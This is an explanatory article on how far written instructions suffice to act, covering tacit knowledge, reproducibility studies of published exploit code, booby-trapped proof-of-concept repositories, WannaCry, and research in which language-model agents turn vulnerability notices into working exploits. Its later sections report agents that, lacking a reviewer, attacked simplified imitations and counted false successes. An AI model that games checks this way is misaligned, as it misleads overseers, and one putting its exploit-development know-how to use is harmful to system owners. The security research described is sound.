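# Written text that is nearly executable: exploit code, intrusion manuals and scam scripts

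## Why a description is usually not enough to act on

Nearly executable text is writing that a computer or an ordinary reader can carry out with little added skill, equipment or standing. The most likely examples are exploit code, notices that describe software flaws, manuals for breaking into company networks, and the scripts that scammers follow. Most writing about how people gain money or power is usually not enough to act on. Someone who reads a history of a coup learns how the plotters did it, down to which regiment moved first and who held the radio station by morning, but still has no regiment, no friends on the general staff and no sense of which colonel would waver. A published exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, may work as soon as a reader pastes it into a terminal, the window in which people type commands to a computer. The described-versus-executable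 gap is the distance between having a written account of an action and being able to carry it out, and it is wide for the coup but sometimes close to nothing for the exploit.

The gap between describing a method and being able to carry it out matters for artificial intelligence because language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn chiefly from text that people wrote. A model's plan for obtaining money draws on what people have written about obtaining money. If those authors left out the skill that made their methods work, the plan probably lacks it too, but if they wrote something that runs as it stands, the plan may also run. Developers also train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, so a model can learn things that no author wrote down. People disagree about whether plans drawn from human writing are dangerous, and a later section covers that dispute. Money,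 computing power and access to systems are power-relevant resources, meaning that they are useful for many further ends. Some of them can be obtained through a text-native channel, which requires only sending and receiving text or code, and much then depends on how complete the writing about that channel is.

### What practitioners know and do not write down

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell." The standard example is riding a bicycle, which most adults can do but hardly any could explain, and which nobody teaches a child through a list of instructions. Strictly, tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. For judging a manual, it is more useful to define it loosely as any skill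 that practitioners have but that their written instructions leave out, whatever the reason.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, looked for such knowledge in the building of TEA lasers, where anyone could tell success from failure. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, where an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, announced the first one early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports interviews at all seven and at the North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

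Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, some of them with preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. Papers citing the original were appearing at about thirteen a quarter at the time. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had hired somebody who had worked there. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser.

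The written descriptions fell short in several ways. The authors held some information back. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always shows that you have done it but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The authors were also unaware of some details that mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a property that people then thought insignificant, and a scientist at Origin spotted this only because of his earlier experience. Some of the guidance was too strict. One source laboratory passed on equations for the curved profile of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make the electrodes. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins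 thought that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this point alone.

This is one device in one small field, and Collins conceded that the field, being new and experimental, was probably unusually well suited to his thesis. He did not claim that building the laser from print was impossible. A later article gave better instructions, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins went to press before the outcome was known. In a second case he studied, Russian scientists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Western laboratories did not successfully repeat the measurement until 1999, some twenty years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the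 Q of Sapphire*, attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not been transferred.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons, even though so much about them is public. If a generation of designers died without successors, they argued, later designers would have to reinvent the weapons in part. Their first evidence is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By 1943 the physics was in good order, and the physicist Eugene Wigner warned a colleague against joining because the work would be too easy. According to the version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first staffing plan, from 1942, allowed for eighteen scientists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about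 3,000, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had expected to be routine.

The spread of the atomic bomb comes closer to an experiment. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists, who were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, then set out to copy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that this took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken, though they admit that some of that time went into producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, so missing skill cannot be the whole explanation there. Even a perfect text would supply none of the things that Dennis, in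 *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, says a state needs besides the will: fissile material, processing plants, money, a site, and institutions able to run a large construction project.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers were modelling explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still insisted that the programs did not replace judgement. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft but gave up because, he said, "It's too dynamic." This testimony is somewhat less reliable because experts have an interest in saying that nobody can replace them, and these experts were facing a possible end to nuclear testing.

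The Nth Country Experiment is evidence on the other side. *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, in Nautilus, describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to produce a credible design from unclassified sources, and they did. But a design is still a description, and they did not have to build anything. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device reasonably quickly. How far a description falls short depends partly on how good the result has to be.

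### When the reader is a machine

A computer program is run by an interpreter, software that carries out code one instruction after another and supplies no judgement. A cook who reads "a pinch of salt" fills in the amount, but an interpreter given no amount stops or does something the programmer never meant. A working program therefore has to include everything the machine needs, even the details a human reader would supply without noticing. Collins's scientists could leave out the transformer because their own skill and habits made up for the omission, whereas a programmer who leaves out a step usually finds out on the first run.

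The completeness holds only for the setting in which the program ran. Code written for one version of an operating system, with certain add-ons installed and certain options switched on, can fail on a machine that is set up differently. Authors forget to mention these conditions for the same reason the laser builders did, because they never had to think about them in their own setup. The next section gives figures for how often published exploits run as written.

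American judges have had to say what sets code apart from other instructions, because programmers have claimed the protection that the First Amendment to the US constitution gives to speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. In 1999 Judge Fletcher, writing for a federal appeals court, held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, quotes her as saying that cryptographers write code to convey ideas much as mathematicians write equations and economists draw graphs. The ruling has little force as precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew it for a rehearing, and the government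 loosened the rules before the rehearing took place.

Two years later another appeals court considered DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. Film studios had won an order against publishing it, and the defendants argued that code is no different from a blueprint or a recipe. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the judges agreed in part. They accepted that code can be speech, because a programmer who reads it learns from it. But a recipe, they wrote, "cannot yield any functional result without human comprehension of its content", nor without a human decision and human action, while code can require as little as a click of a mouse. They concluded that code has an expressive element, which informs a reader, and a functional one, which makes a machine do something. They recognized that somebody still has to choose to run it, but quoted the trial judge, who thought it only rational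 to assume that once a program for bypassing a digital lock is in circulation, somebody will use it.

The same opinion discusses an earlier case in which the defendants sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The defendants told customers to follow it "with no second-guessing". The court refused to treat the software's signals as protected speech, although they were ordinary words addressed to people, because the sellers meant them to work "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". So a text in plain English can also be functional if its reader follows it mechanically. A person reading a script over the telephone comes fairly close to doing that.

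Courts still distinguish between what code expresses and what it does. In February 2026, Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* dealt with computer files for printing guns. The judges accepted that code can be protected speech, but, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), they found that the company had not presented enough facts to show that its code was expressive. The expressive part of a text decides how far the law protects it, but only the functional part determines whether someone can act on it. A single file can have plenty of both, so a security engineer may study an exploit to learn how a flaw works while a thief runs the same exploit.

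### Vulnerabilities, exploits and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. For example, a password-reset page might never check whether the person asking owns the account. An exploit is the code or input that makes use of the flaw. People who find vulnerabilities often publish a proof of concept (PoC), a short program or set of steps that shows the flaw is real but may do far less than a thief would want. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities is called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and each entry is also called a CVE. An entry has an identifier and a short description of the flaw, which by itself is usually not enough to exploit it.

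A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so they have no repair, or patch, to offer. Once someone discloses it, it is called an n-day (or "one-day" in early papers). A patch usually exists by then, but each machine remains vulnerable until its owner installs it.

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it uses tools such as a terminal, sees the results and decides the next step. A chatbot hands over a text with any gaps in knowledge left in it, but an agent can try to fill them by running the text, reading the error message, changing a line and running it again. The laser builders did roughly the same between visits, though each attempt cost them far more. The method works only where a failed attempt leaves some visible trace and doesn't rule out another try.

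### Five questions for any set of instructions

The laser, the bomb and the court cases suggest what to ask of any text that seems to show how to obtain something.

1. What carries the text out, and is it always available? Most computers can run an interpreter at any hour. A skilled experimenter, an accomplice or a victim who believes the story is harder to come by.
2. How much is missing, and can it be recovered? A secret may come out in a telephone call. A detail that the author never noticed, like the transformer, will not.
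3. Does failure show, and is another try cheap? One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. It failed, they could not tell why, and they gave up.
4. Does success deliver the resource or only a step towards it? Getting into a computer is not the same as having money, and a thief with stolen credentials still has to turn them into funds he can spend, which is known as cashing out.
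5. Does the target change once the text is known? Plutonium behaves the same after publication. The owner of a flawed program can read the notice that an attacker reads, and install the patch.

The price of a retry matters so much because the average cost of one success is *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of each attempt and *p* is its probability of success. Instructions that work one time in a hundred cost a dollar per success if a try costs a cent, and £50,000 if a try costs £500, as a cheap laser did. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody reacts to them. Neither assumption is safe. If every attempt lacks the same unmentioned part, the hundredth will fail for the same reason as the first. A bank that sees ninety-nine odd logins may well block the next one.

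A bread recipe needs a person with an oven to carry it out. Such people are common, though not always available. The recipe leaves out a good deal, such as how sticky the dough should feel, what "until doubled" looks like in a cold kitchen, and whether the reader's oven runs hot. A beginner can recover most of this by asking someone who bakes or through four or five failed attempts. A flat loaf is easy to notice, but it appears only after several hours and does not reveal its cause, which might be the yeast, the heat or too little kneading. Another try takes some flour and an afternoon. Success is enough for a reader who wanted bread, but it is only a small step for one who wanted a bakery's income and still needs premises, customers and a licence. Publishing a recipe does not change how flour behaves, so one that worked a century ago generally still works.

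A one-line program is different, because an interpreter can carry it out for free on nearly any computer. Suppose the line fetches a shop's public web page each morning and copies out the price of a certain camera. It may need something in its setting that the author forgot to mention, such as an installed add-on, but the first error message will often identify what is missing. Most failures show within a second and trying again takes almost no effort, so even a clumsy user can get the program working through repeated attempts. Silent failures are harder to catch. If the line copies the price before the discount, no error appears, and the user may trust the wrong number for weeks.

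The line only returns a price, and the user still needs the money to buy the camera. Unlike flour, the shop can also act in ways that stop the line from working. It may redesign the page for its own reasons and break the line by accident. The line can also stop working because too many people run it, since shop staff who notice the traffic may block all automated visitors.

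## Published exploit code and how often it runs as written

Researchers have tested whether public reports of software flaws work as written by installing the vulnerable programs and following the reports. When they worked from a single report, they failed more often than they succeeded, even though a published exploit seems like the clearest case of text that works for whoever has it.

### Following the instructions

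Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, tried to reproduce 368 Linux software vulnerabilities from the previous 17 years. All were memory errors, which let an attacker crash a program or get into the system by altering the program's memory. The five analysts had discovered more than 20 new vulnerabilities, so their failures were unlikely to be due to lack of skill. They followed a fixed procedure so that the results would reflect the reports and not their own ingenuity. Where a report left out something any professional could supply, they used a standard default, such as a Linux release from about the year of the report. If they could not find the software version or the proof-of-concept exploit, they counted the attempt as a failure.

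The analysts began with the five websites that the CVE entries cited most often, using one site at a time. Reports on SecurityTracker were enough to reproduce 4.5% of the vulnerabilities that the site covered. The figure was 29.5% for Exploit-DB, an archive of exploits, and 43.8% for OpenWall, the best of the five. The analysts then read all 4,694 pages that the CVE entries linked to, directly or through one other page. With this information combined, they could reproduce 202 of the 368 vulnerabilities, or 54.9%.

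These experiments took about 1,600 hours. The analysts then gave up the fixed procedure and spent another 2,000 hours debugging the 166 failures by hand, about twelve hours on each. That raised the success rate to 95.9%, but all five analysts failed on the remaining fifteen vulnerabilities.

The table shows how often each piece of information was still missing after the analysts had pooled all the references but before they began debugging.

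| Missing information | 202 successes | 166 failures |
|---|---|---|
| How to install the software | 96.5% | 93.4% |
| How to configure it | 94.1% | 80.1% |
| How to tell that the flaw has been triggered | 22.3% | 52.4% |
| Operating system | 17.3% | 29.5% |
| How to use the PoC to trigger the flaw | 6.9% | 50.0% |
| The PoC itself | 0% | 25.9% |
| Software version | 0% | 0.6% |

Hardly anyone explained how to install or configure the software, but this usually made no difference because the default settings worked. Instructions for triggering the flaw mattered much more. A proof of concept (PoC) may be a file to open in a particular program, or code that generates such a file, and a user who doesn't know which kind they have can run it correctly and see nothing happen. The figure of zero successes when the PoC was missing is less informative than it looks, because the analysts' rules made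 success impossible without one.

The debugging confirmed this ranking. The default trigger method was wrong in 74 cases, the default installation in 43 and the PoC in 38. The analysts corrected errors in 33 PoC files, some as small as a syntax error. Other PoCs lacked whole files, which took days or weeks to find or recreate. One group of flaws resembled the transformer in Collins's laser. The report named a standard Linux package as vulnerable, but the flaws existed only in one distributor's modified version, so installing the standard package would not have reproduced them.

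The analysts counted a crash as success, so they could easily see when an attempt had failed. But if the program kept running, they usually couldn't tell whether the operating system, the trigger method or the PoC was at fault, and had to try combinations. A retry took far less work than rebuilding a laser, but the feedback was less immediate than the error message from a one-line program.

The main difference from the laser builders, who had needed personal contact, is that the analysts found much of the missing information in what other authors had written. In 68 of the 74 cases with the wrong trigger method, they worked out the right one by reading reports of similar vulnerabilities, and they repaired 31 of the 38 faulty PoCs in the same way. They still needed expertise to know which reports were similar and what to take from them. Mu and colleagues also surveyed 43 outside security professionals.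 When information was missing, 35 said they would read and modify the PoC, while only 18 would ask friends or colleagues.

### From half a million reports to a few per cent

Linux memory errors are a narrow sample, and the analysts could get the source code for all the affected software. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a much broader sample in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*. They collected 470,921 PoC reports, each usually a short piece of code with some instructions, from 13 databases and compared them with the 234,982 entries in the CVE catalogue as of July 2024. Only 21.1% of the entries had a PoC report. The share ranged from 10.3% to 43.8% among common types of flaw and was higher for severe flaws.

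The reports were incomplete. On average they contained about 70% of the components that Dang and colleagues looked for, and that average is raised by the title, author and date, which nearly all reports had. Only 58.0% gave the steps for triggering the flaw, and 0.8% described what the reader should see if the attempt succeeded.

To find out how much this mattered, Dang and colleagues drew a random sample of 150 CVEs that had at least one PoC report and asked security researchers and graduate students to reproduce them. Using only the reports, the participants reproduced 42, or 28.0%. Mu's analysts had managed 54.9% in the earlier study, but they could fill gaps with defaults and had read every linked page. When Dang's participants could also use their own knowledge and tools, they reproduced another 76, bringing the total to 118, or 78.7%. They reproduced 27 of the 76 by combining several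 reports on the same flaw. For the other 49 they used a language model, mostly ChatGPT-4o, which proposed missing details, diagnosed errors and in three cases rewrote outdated code. With one well-known Linux flaw, the model traced the error to an incompatible compiler, which the participants had not considered. People still chose what to try and ran the tests in this study, whereas the agents in the next section do both themselves.

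Of the 150 PoCs in the sample, 83 were code and the other 67 were a web address, an input or a series of steps for a person to carry out. The code worked as written in 34 cases, or 41% (the paper prints 51.0%), and the other PoCs worked in 8, or 12%. After repairs, 95% of the code and 58% of the others worked. Dang and colleagues suggest that people who write steps often assume the reader already knows the system, and leave out details a beginner needs. Code was more complete, as one would expect of text that a machine has already had to run.

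Multiplying the two sets of results gives a rough estimate for the whole catalogue. If 21.1% of CVEs have a PoC and 28.0% of those PoCs work as written, about 6% of known vulnerabilities can be reproduced from public text without changes. With repairs, the figure is about 17%.

Both estimates are imprecise. With only 150 cases, chance could move the 28% by about seven percentage points either way, which puts the lower estimate between 4% and 7.5%. Labelling is a bigger problem, because Dang and colleagues matched reports to vulnerabilities by CVE number and only 18.5% of the reports had one. Some of the rest must concern CVEs counted as having no PoC, so the true coverage is probably higher. Others describe flaws that never received a number. More than half of the collection came from two bug trackers, Red Hat's and the PHP programming language's, where people also report ordinary faults.

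However, the 6% is closer to a ceiling on what a novice could use than to an estimate of it, at least among the flaws that the count covers, because reproducing a flaw does not amount to exploiting it. *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) gives the example of a memory error, where the PoC may be an input that corrupts the program's memory, while a full exploit makes the program run the attacker's own code. The first typically crashes a machine, which gains a thief nothing. The participants also worked on machines they had deliberately set up to be vulnerable, which an attacker cannot do to a stranger's server.

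### Code that attacks the person who runs it

Some published exploits do something quite different from what their publishers claim. Exploit-DB checks the code it hosts, but many people look for PoCs on GitHub, where anyone can publish a collection of code, called a repository. Most of the PoC repositories there are copies. *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub* (The, 2026) counted more than 93,000 that referred to only 6,531 vulnerabilities. Some repositories contain no exploit. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) describes a manual check of 200 repositories. The reviewer accepted nearly all of them as relevant to a CVE, but the accepted categories included scanners, patching tools and repositories with no working code.

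El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (*Beyond the Surface*, 2022) searched 47,285 repositories for proof-of-concept exploits that attack their own user. They looked for disguised code, contact with known malicious internet addresses, and bundled Windows programs that antivirus services flagged for reasons unrelated to the advertised flaw. They found such signs in 899 repositories, or 1.9%. One repository advertised as an exploit for BlueKeep, a Windows flaw, instead fetched malware in circulation since at least 2013. Security Affairs quoted a figure of 10.3% from the first version of the paper, which the researchers have since revised. In their later study, which removed duplicates, the share was about 2.5%, or 508 of 20,423.

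These counts are of suspicious signs, not confirmed attacks. The 899 include 41 decoys that a security researcher, Curtis Brazzell, had planted to see how many people would run a PoC without reading it. According to El Yadmani and colleagues, a remarkably high number did. The search would also have missed any trick that its few tests did not cover. At least three quarters of both the malicious and the other repositories had no stars, GitHub's mark of approval, so popularity does not help tell them apart. Datadog Security Labs traced 49 booby-trapped repositories to a single group of attackers, who had disguised dozens of them as exploits for known flaws.

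Fakes, at around 2%, are a much less common reason for failure than missing information, but they can do more harm. An incomplete PoC wastes a few hours, while a fake may give someone else the user's passwords or control of their computer. Trying another PoC after a failure therefore carries some risk, even if it takes little effort. Anyone who runs unvetted PoCs, by hand or with an agent, needs an isolated machine.

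### How publication uses up an exploit

Even a complete and genuine exploit becomes less useful once it is public, because each owner who installs the patch removes one target. One paper found that people create most repositories close to the date a vulnerability becomes public, so the supply of exploit code rises just as defenders start paying attention.

A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can see which lines the maintainers changed. Of the 43 professionals whom Mu and colleagues surveyed, 31 compare the code before and after a patch when they need to reconstruct a vulnerability. Defenders do this too, but an attacker can use what the patch reveals against anyone who has not yet installed it. How long an n-day stays useful then depends mostly on how slowly owners update. People were still creating repositories for older flaws years after disclosure, and criminals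 were still using several of the best-known ones.

Exploits also become harder to run as the software around them disappears. In the 32 cases where Dang and colleagues' participants never succeeded, the most common obstacle was setting up the right environment. The vulnerable versions of eight open-source programs were no longer available. A forgotten server may still be running one of them, but an attacker would have to find that server and would have no other copy to practise on.

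### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known exception is EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. The US National Security Agency developed it and kept it secret, but a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in April 2017. E-Commerce Times reported that Microsoft blamed the theft of the agency's tool for the attack that followed.

Microsoft had already issued a patch on 14 March, but many owners had not installed it. According to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*, security researchers reported within the same month that tens of thousands of computers carried DoublePulsar, a hidden means of entry from the same leak. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, somebody released WannaCry. It was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to restore them. It was also a worm, so it copied itself from one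 machine to the next without anyone clicking on anything.

An earlier version of WannaCry was circulating in February. *WannaCry* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, a security firm that tracked the later outbreak, calls this version a humble piece of ransomware. The ransomware's makers caused a worldwide outbreak by adding code that someone else had written and tested. Kryptos Logic concluded that a single person with public tools could now do as much damage as a state. The outbreak is weak evidence for that, because the firm also describes code that WannaCry shared with malware from the Lazarus group, which investigators have linked to North Korea. The makers may have been skilled people backed by a state.

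Estimates of WannaCry's reach depend on what they count. Mu and colleagues put it at more than 300,000 computers, and Kryptos Logic likewise estimates that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand. The firm adds another two to three million machines that the worm entered without encrypting anything. Dark Reading's *WannaCry* calls these attempts rather than infections, which is fair if the aim is to measure harm. But if Kryptos Logic is right, the exploit worked on those machines and only the ransom program stopped, so the larger number better indicates how often the code ran as written. The firm inferred that number from about 727,000 internet addresses, many of them shared by several computers, and it had some interest in a large total because its own researcher had halted the damage.

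EternalBlue succeeded so widely because millions of Windows machines were running the same service in much the same form, whereas Mu's analysts had to work out an operating system, an installation and a trigger method for each flaw. The agency's programmers had also debugged the code before the leak. Most exploit text lacks both advantages, which is why the average report fails at the first attempt. But an attacker does not have to use an average report. Six per cent of the CVE catalogue is about 14,000 vulnerabilities, and a person who can test many of them needs only one that works on a common program whose owners are slow to update it.

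The WannaCry outbreak stopped because of a peculiarity in the attackers' own code. The program kept trying to reach a web address that did not exist, and was written to shut down if it got an answer. A Kryptos Logic researcher known as MalwareTech noticed the requests and registered the address as part of his normal work of tracking infected machines, without knowing what this would do. Quartz reported that the program stopped spreading within seconds. Kryptos Logic thinks the check was probably a failed attempt to detect when researchers were studying the program. Other attackers then tried to knock the address offline, which could have restarted the encryption, but the firm kept it running. Although anyone able to edit the program could have removed the check, the copies that appeared only contained new addresses, which researchers quickly registered too.

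WannaCry spread widely but earned very little. *WannaCry Ransoms Suddenly Leave Attackers’ Bitcoin Wallets* (Meyer, 2017) reported that the attackers withdrew about $140,000 at the beginning of August, or roughly 47 cents for each of 300,000 disrupted computers. Kevin O'Brien, head of the security company GreatHorn, told E-Commerce Times that the publicity and the early discovery of the shutdown address had kept the total low, and that the program was badly written for making a profit. Turning access to a computer into money also takes further steps, which the later section on cashing out describes. The attackers had directed every victim to the same few bitcoin addresses, and so many people were watching these that few expected anyone to try to move the money.

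## Language models that turn vulnerability notices into exploits

Most published reports of software flaws leave out some of what is needed to exploit them. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether a language model can supply the missing parts by itself, given only the notice that describes a flaw or the patch that repairs it. The models' success rates have not risen steadily, because researchers have also made the task harder. In 2024 they set fairly simple attacks, mostly on websites, and by 2026 they were asking models to take control of Windows.

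### Fifteen flaws and a web search

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 against 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, most of them in websites and web tools. The agent was 91 lines of code and could browse pages, search the web, edit files and use a terminal. Given each vulnerability's CVE description, it exploited 13 of the 15. Without the descriptions, it exploited one. Nine other models and two widely used vulnerability scanners exploited none.

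In the 87% figure, a flaw counts as exploited if any of five attempts worked. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52, which works out to $8.80 per exploit. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time, though they called these figures rough estimates. The average also includes two flaws that the agent never exploited, where more attempts might only have raised the cost. The sample was favourable too, since the researchers had left out flaws that they could not reproduce, including some with descriptions that were too vague.

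They concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, but their figures support this only in part. Without the description, the agent identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. The description seems to have helped with more than finding the flaw, although five cases are too few to be sure.

Rohlf (2024) argued in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that an agent that could search the web had probably just fetched public exploits, a simpler explanation for the high score. He found such exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, most of them only a few lines long. The entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue, linked to them. When he gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions and nothing else, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

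Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, and that the agent exploited nine of those 11. This makes it unlikely that the model had memorized the exploits, but it doesn't answer Rohlf's objection, because an agent can look up exploits its model never memorized. Rohlf tested only one flaw, so his results don't settle the question either. Fang and colleagues kept their prompts out of the paper at OpenAI's request, and Rohlf complained that nobody could check what the agent had done without its code and output.

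An attacker would not care whether the agent wrote the exploit or found it, as long as it ran. But when a flaw has no public exploit, the agent has to write one. Most flaws seem to be of this kind, since Dang and colleagues found proof-of-concept reports for only about a fifth of the CVE catalogue.

### From a notice to a proof of concept

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much larger test. Its system, CVE-GENIE, divides the work among several agents running on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. One agent summarizes the CVE entry, the security pages it links to and the patch. Others install the vulnerable version of the software, write an exploit, and write a program that checks whether the exploit worked. Further agents review the results.

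The researchers ran CVE-GENIE on 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025. All were newer than the models' training data and in software with public source code. The system had up to three runs at each one and reproduced 428, or 51%. The average cost was $2.77 per vulnerability, or about $5.40 per success if that average includes the failures.

This test comes closer to answering Rohlf, because the researchers recorded which flaws had a published PoC. They report that 231 of the 428 successes had none. That figure is hard to accept, because it would mean that the agents did better without a PoC than with one. Their breakdown of the 25 most common types of flaw, which covers 590 of the 841 flaws, suggests the opposite. Adding up its rows gives a success rate of 56% for flaws with a published PoC and 43% for those without. By either count, the agents wrote many working PoCs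 that they could not simply have copied from the notice.

Ullah and colleagues also tested the system with less information on 15 vulnerabilities it had already reproduced several times. It reproduced 11 without the security advisories, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the CVE description. These were deliberately easy cases, so the 60% success rate with only the description is a poor guide to vulnerabilities in general, but a short description is sometimes enough. Missing information also made reproduction slower and more expensive. One flaw took nine minutes and $0.67 with the patch and the description, and 20 minutes and $4.50, over two runs, with only the description.

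When the agents could not install a program, they sometimes built a simplified imitation and attacked that. In a test on the same 15 vulnerabilities, removing the reviewing agents cut the number of genuine reproductions to eight and raised the number of false ones by 47%. Without a reviewer to reject a fake success, an agent has no reason to try again. Dividing the work among agents also mattered, since a single o3 agent with the same tools reproduced none of the 15.

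Many of the failures had little to do with writing exploits. *FORGE* (2026), a later paper on a similar system, lists 110 cases in which CVE-GENIE could not set up the software, 198 in which it ran out of time or money, and 52 other technical errors. Ullah and colleagues report that about two-fifths of the runs that exhausted their budget got stuck while building the software. Agents reproduced 73% of the flaws in code libraries, which a package manager can usually install with one command, but only 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs.

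Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the same division in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*. They tried 20 agents and tested the best three on 80 web vulnerabilities. The agents did reasonably well on flaws in libraries but consistently failed on services made of several components, such as a website that needs a separate database. Their exploit code often ran without triggering the flaw because they had configured the service wrongly or could not log in. When the researchers gave them incomplete login information, performance fell by more than a third.

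The same team then built its own agent system, Cve2PoC, which separates choosing an attack from writing the code. After a failure, it checks whether the code contains a mistake or the plan is wrong. In *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on 617 vulnerabilities from two existing collections. It reproduced 82.9% of the 387 flaws in JavaScript packages, taking a little over two minutes on average, and 54.3% of the 230 in a more varied set. The best rival system, running on the same language model, reproduced 71.6% and 33.9%. Without its planning stage, Cve2PoC reproduced 53.7% of the JavaScript flaws.

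Those rates are higher than CVE-GENIE's, but the task was easier. The first collection consisted largely of older flaws with published exploits, and the model may have seen some of them in training. Liu and colleagues name training data as a likely reason why success varied so much with a flaw's year of publication. The second collection came with a prepared environment for every flaw, so the agent did not have to build one. A language model also helped judge whether an attack had worked, so some of the reported successes may be false.

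Two freely downloadable models came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a sample of 100 JavaScript flaws. GPT-5.2 reproduced 77% of them. The other two reproduced 68% and 66% on a single workstation with an ordinary graphics card, though they took six to ten times as long. No company can monitor or refuse requests to a model that runs on the user's own computer.

By then researchers were also testing agents on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where flaws are usually harder to exploit. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested agents on 100 of the kernel's N-day vulnerabilities, all known to be exploitable, and they reproduced just over half. Taking tools away from the agents made little difference. The most critical information was the explanation published with the patch, a few sentences of ordinary prose that the maintainers had written for one another.

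### From a crash to control

CVE-GENIE and the systems that followed it mostly had to show only that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually needs more than that. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a series of tests that measured how much further models could go. Claude Mythos Preview prompted the tests. The company had decided in April not to release this model generally because of its skill at attacking software. Anthropic's researchers had first asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws, which produced striking examples but no comparable success rate.

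In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported results from two tests designed by academics. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built one of them, ExploitBench, from 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and must progress from triggering the flaw to running code of its choice. Mythos Preview reached that final stage on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting its best result from several attempts. No other model reached it on any flaw with the standard setup, though one did on two flaws with private software built around it.

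Researchers from Berkeley and other universities built ExploitGym, which gives a model a program's source code, a description of a flaw and an input that already triggers it. The model then has two hours to turn this into unauthorized control of the program, with several common defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws, or 17%. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, succeeded on 15. The testers did not count another 69 targets that Mythos Preview broke into through a flaw other than the one it was given.

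Even when given a working proof of concept (PoC) that triggers the vulnerability, the strongest model in Anthropic's report succeeded only 17% of the time. This figure and CVE-GENIE's 51% cannot both describe "turning notices into exploits", because CVE-GENIE's mostly measures the step from notice to PoC, while Anthropic's measures the step from PoC to control.

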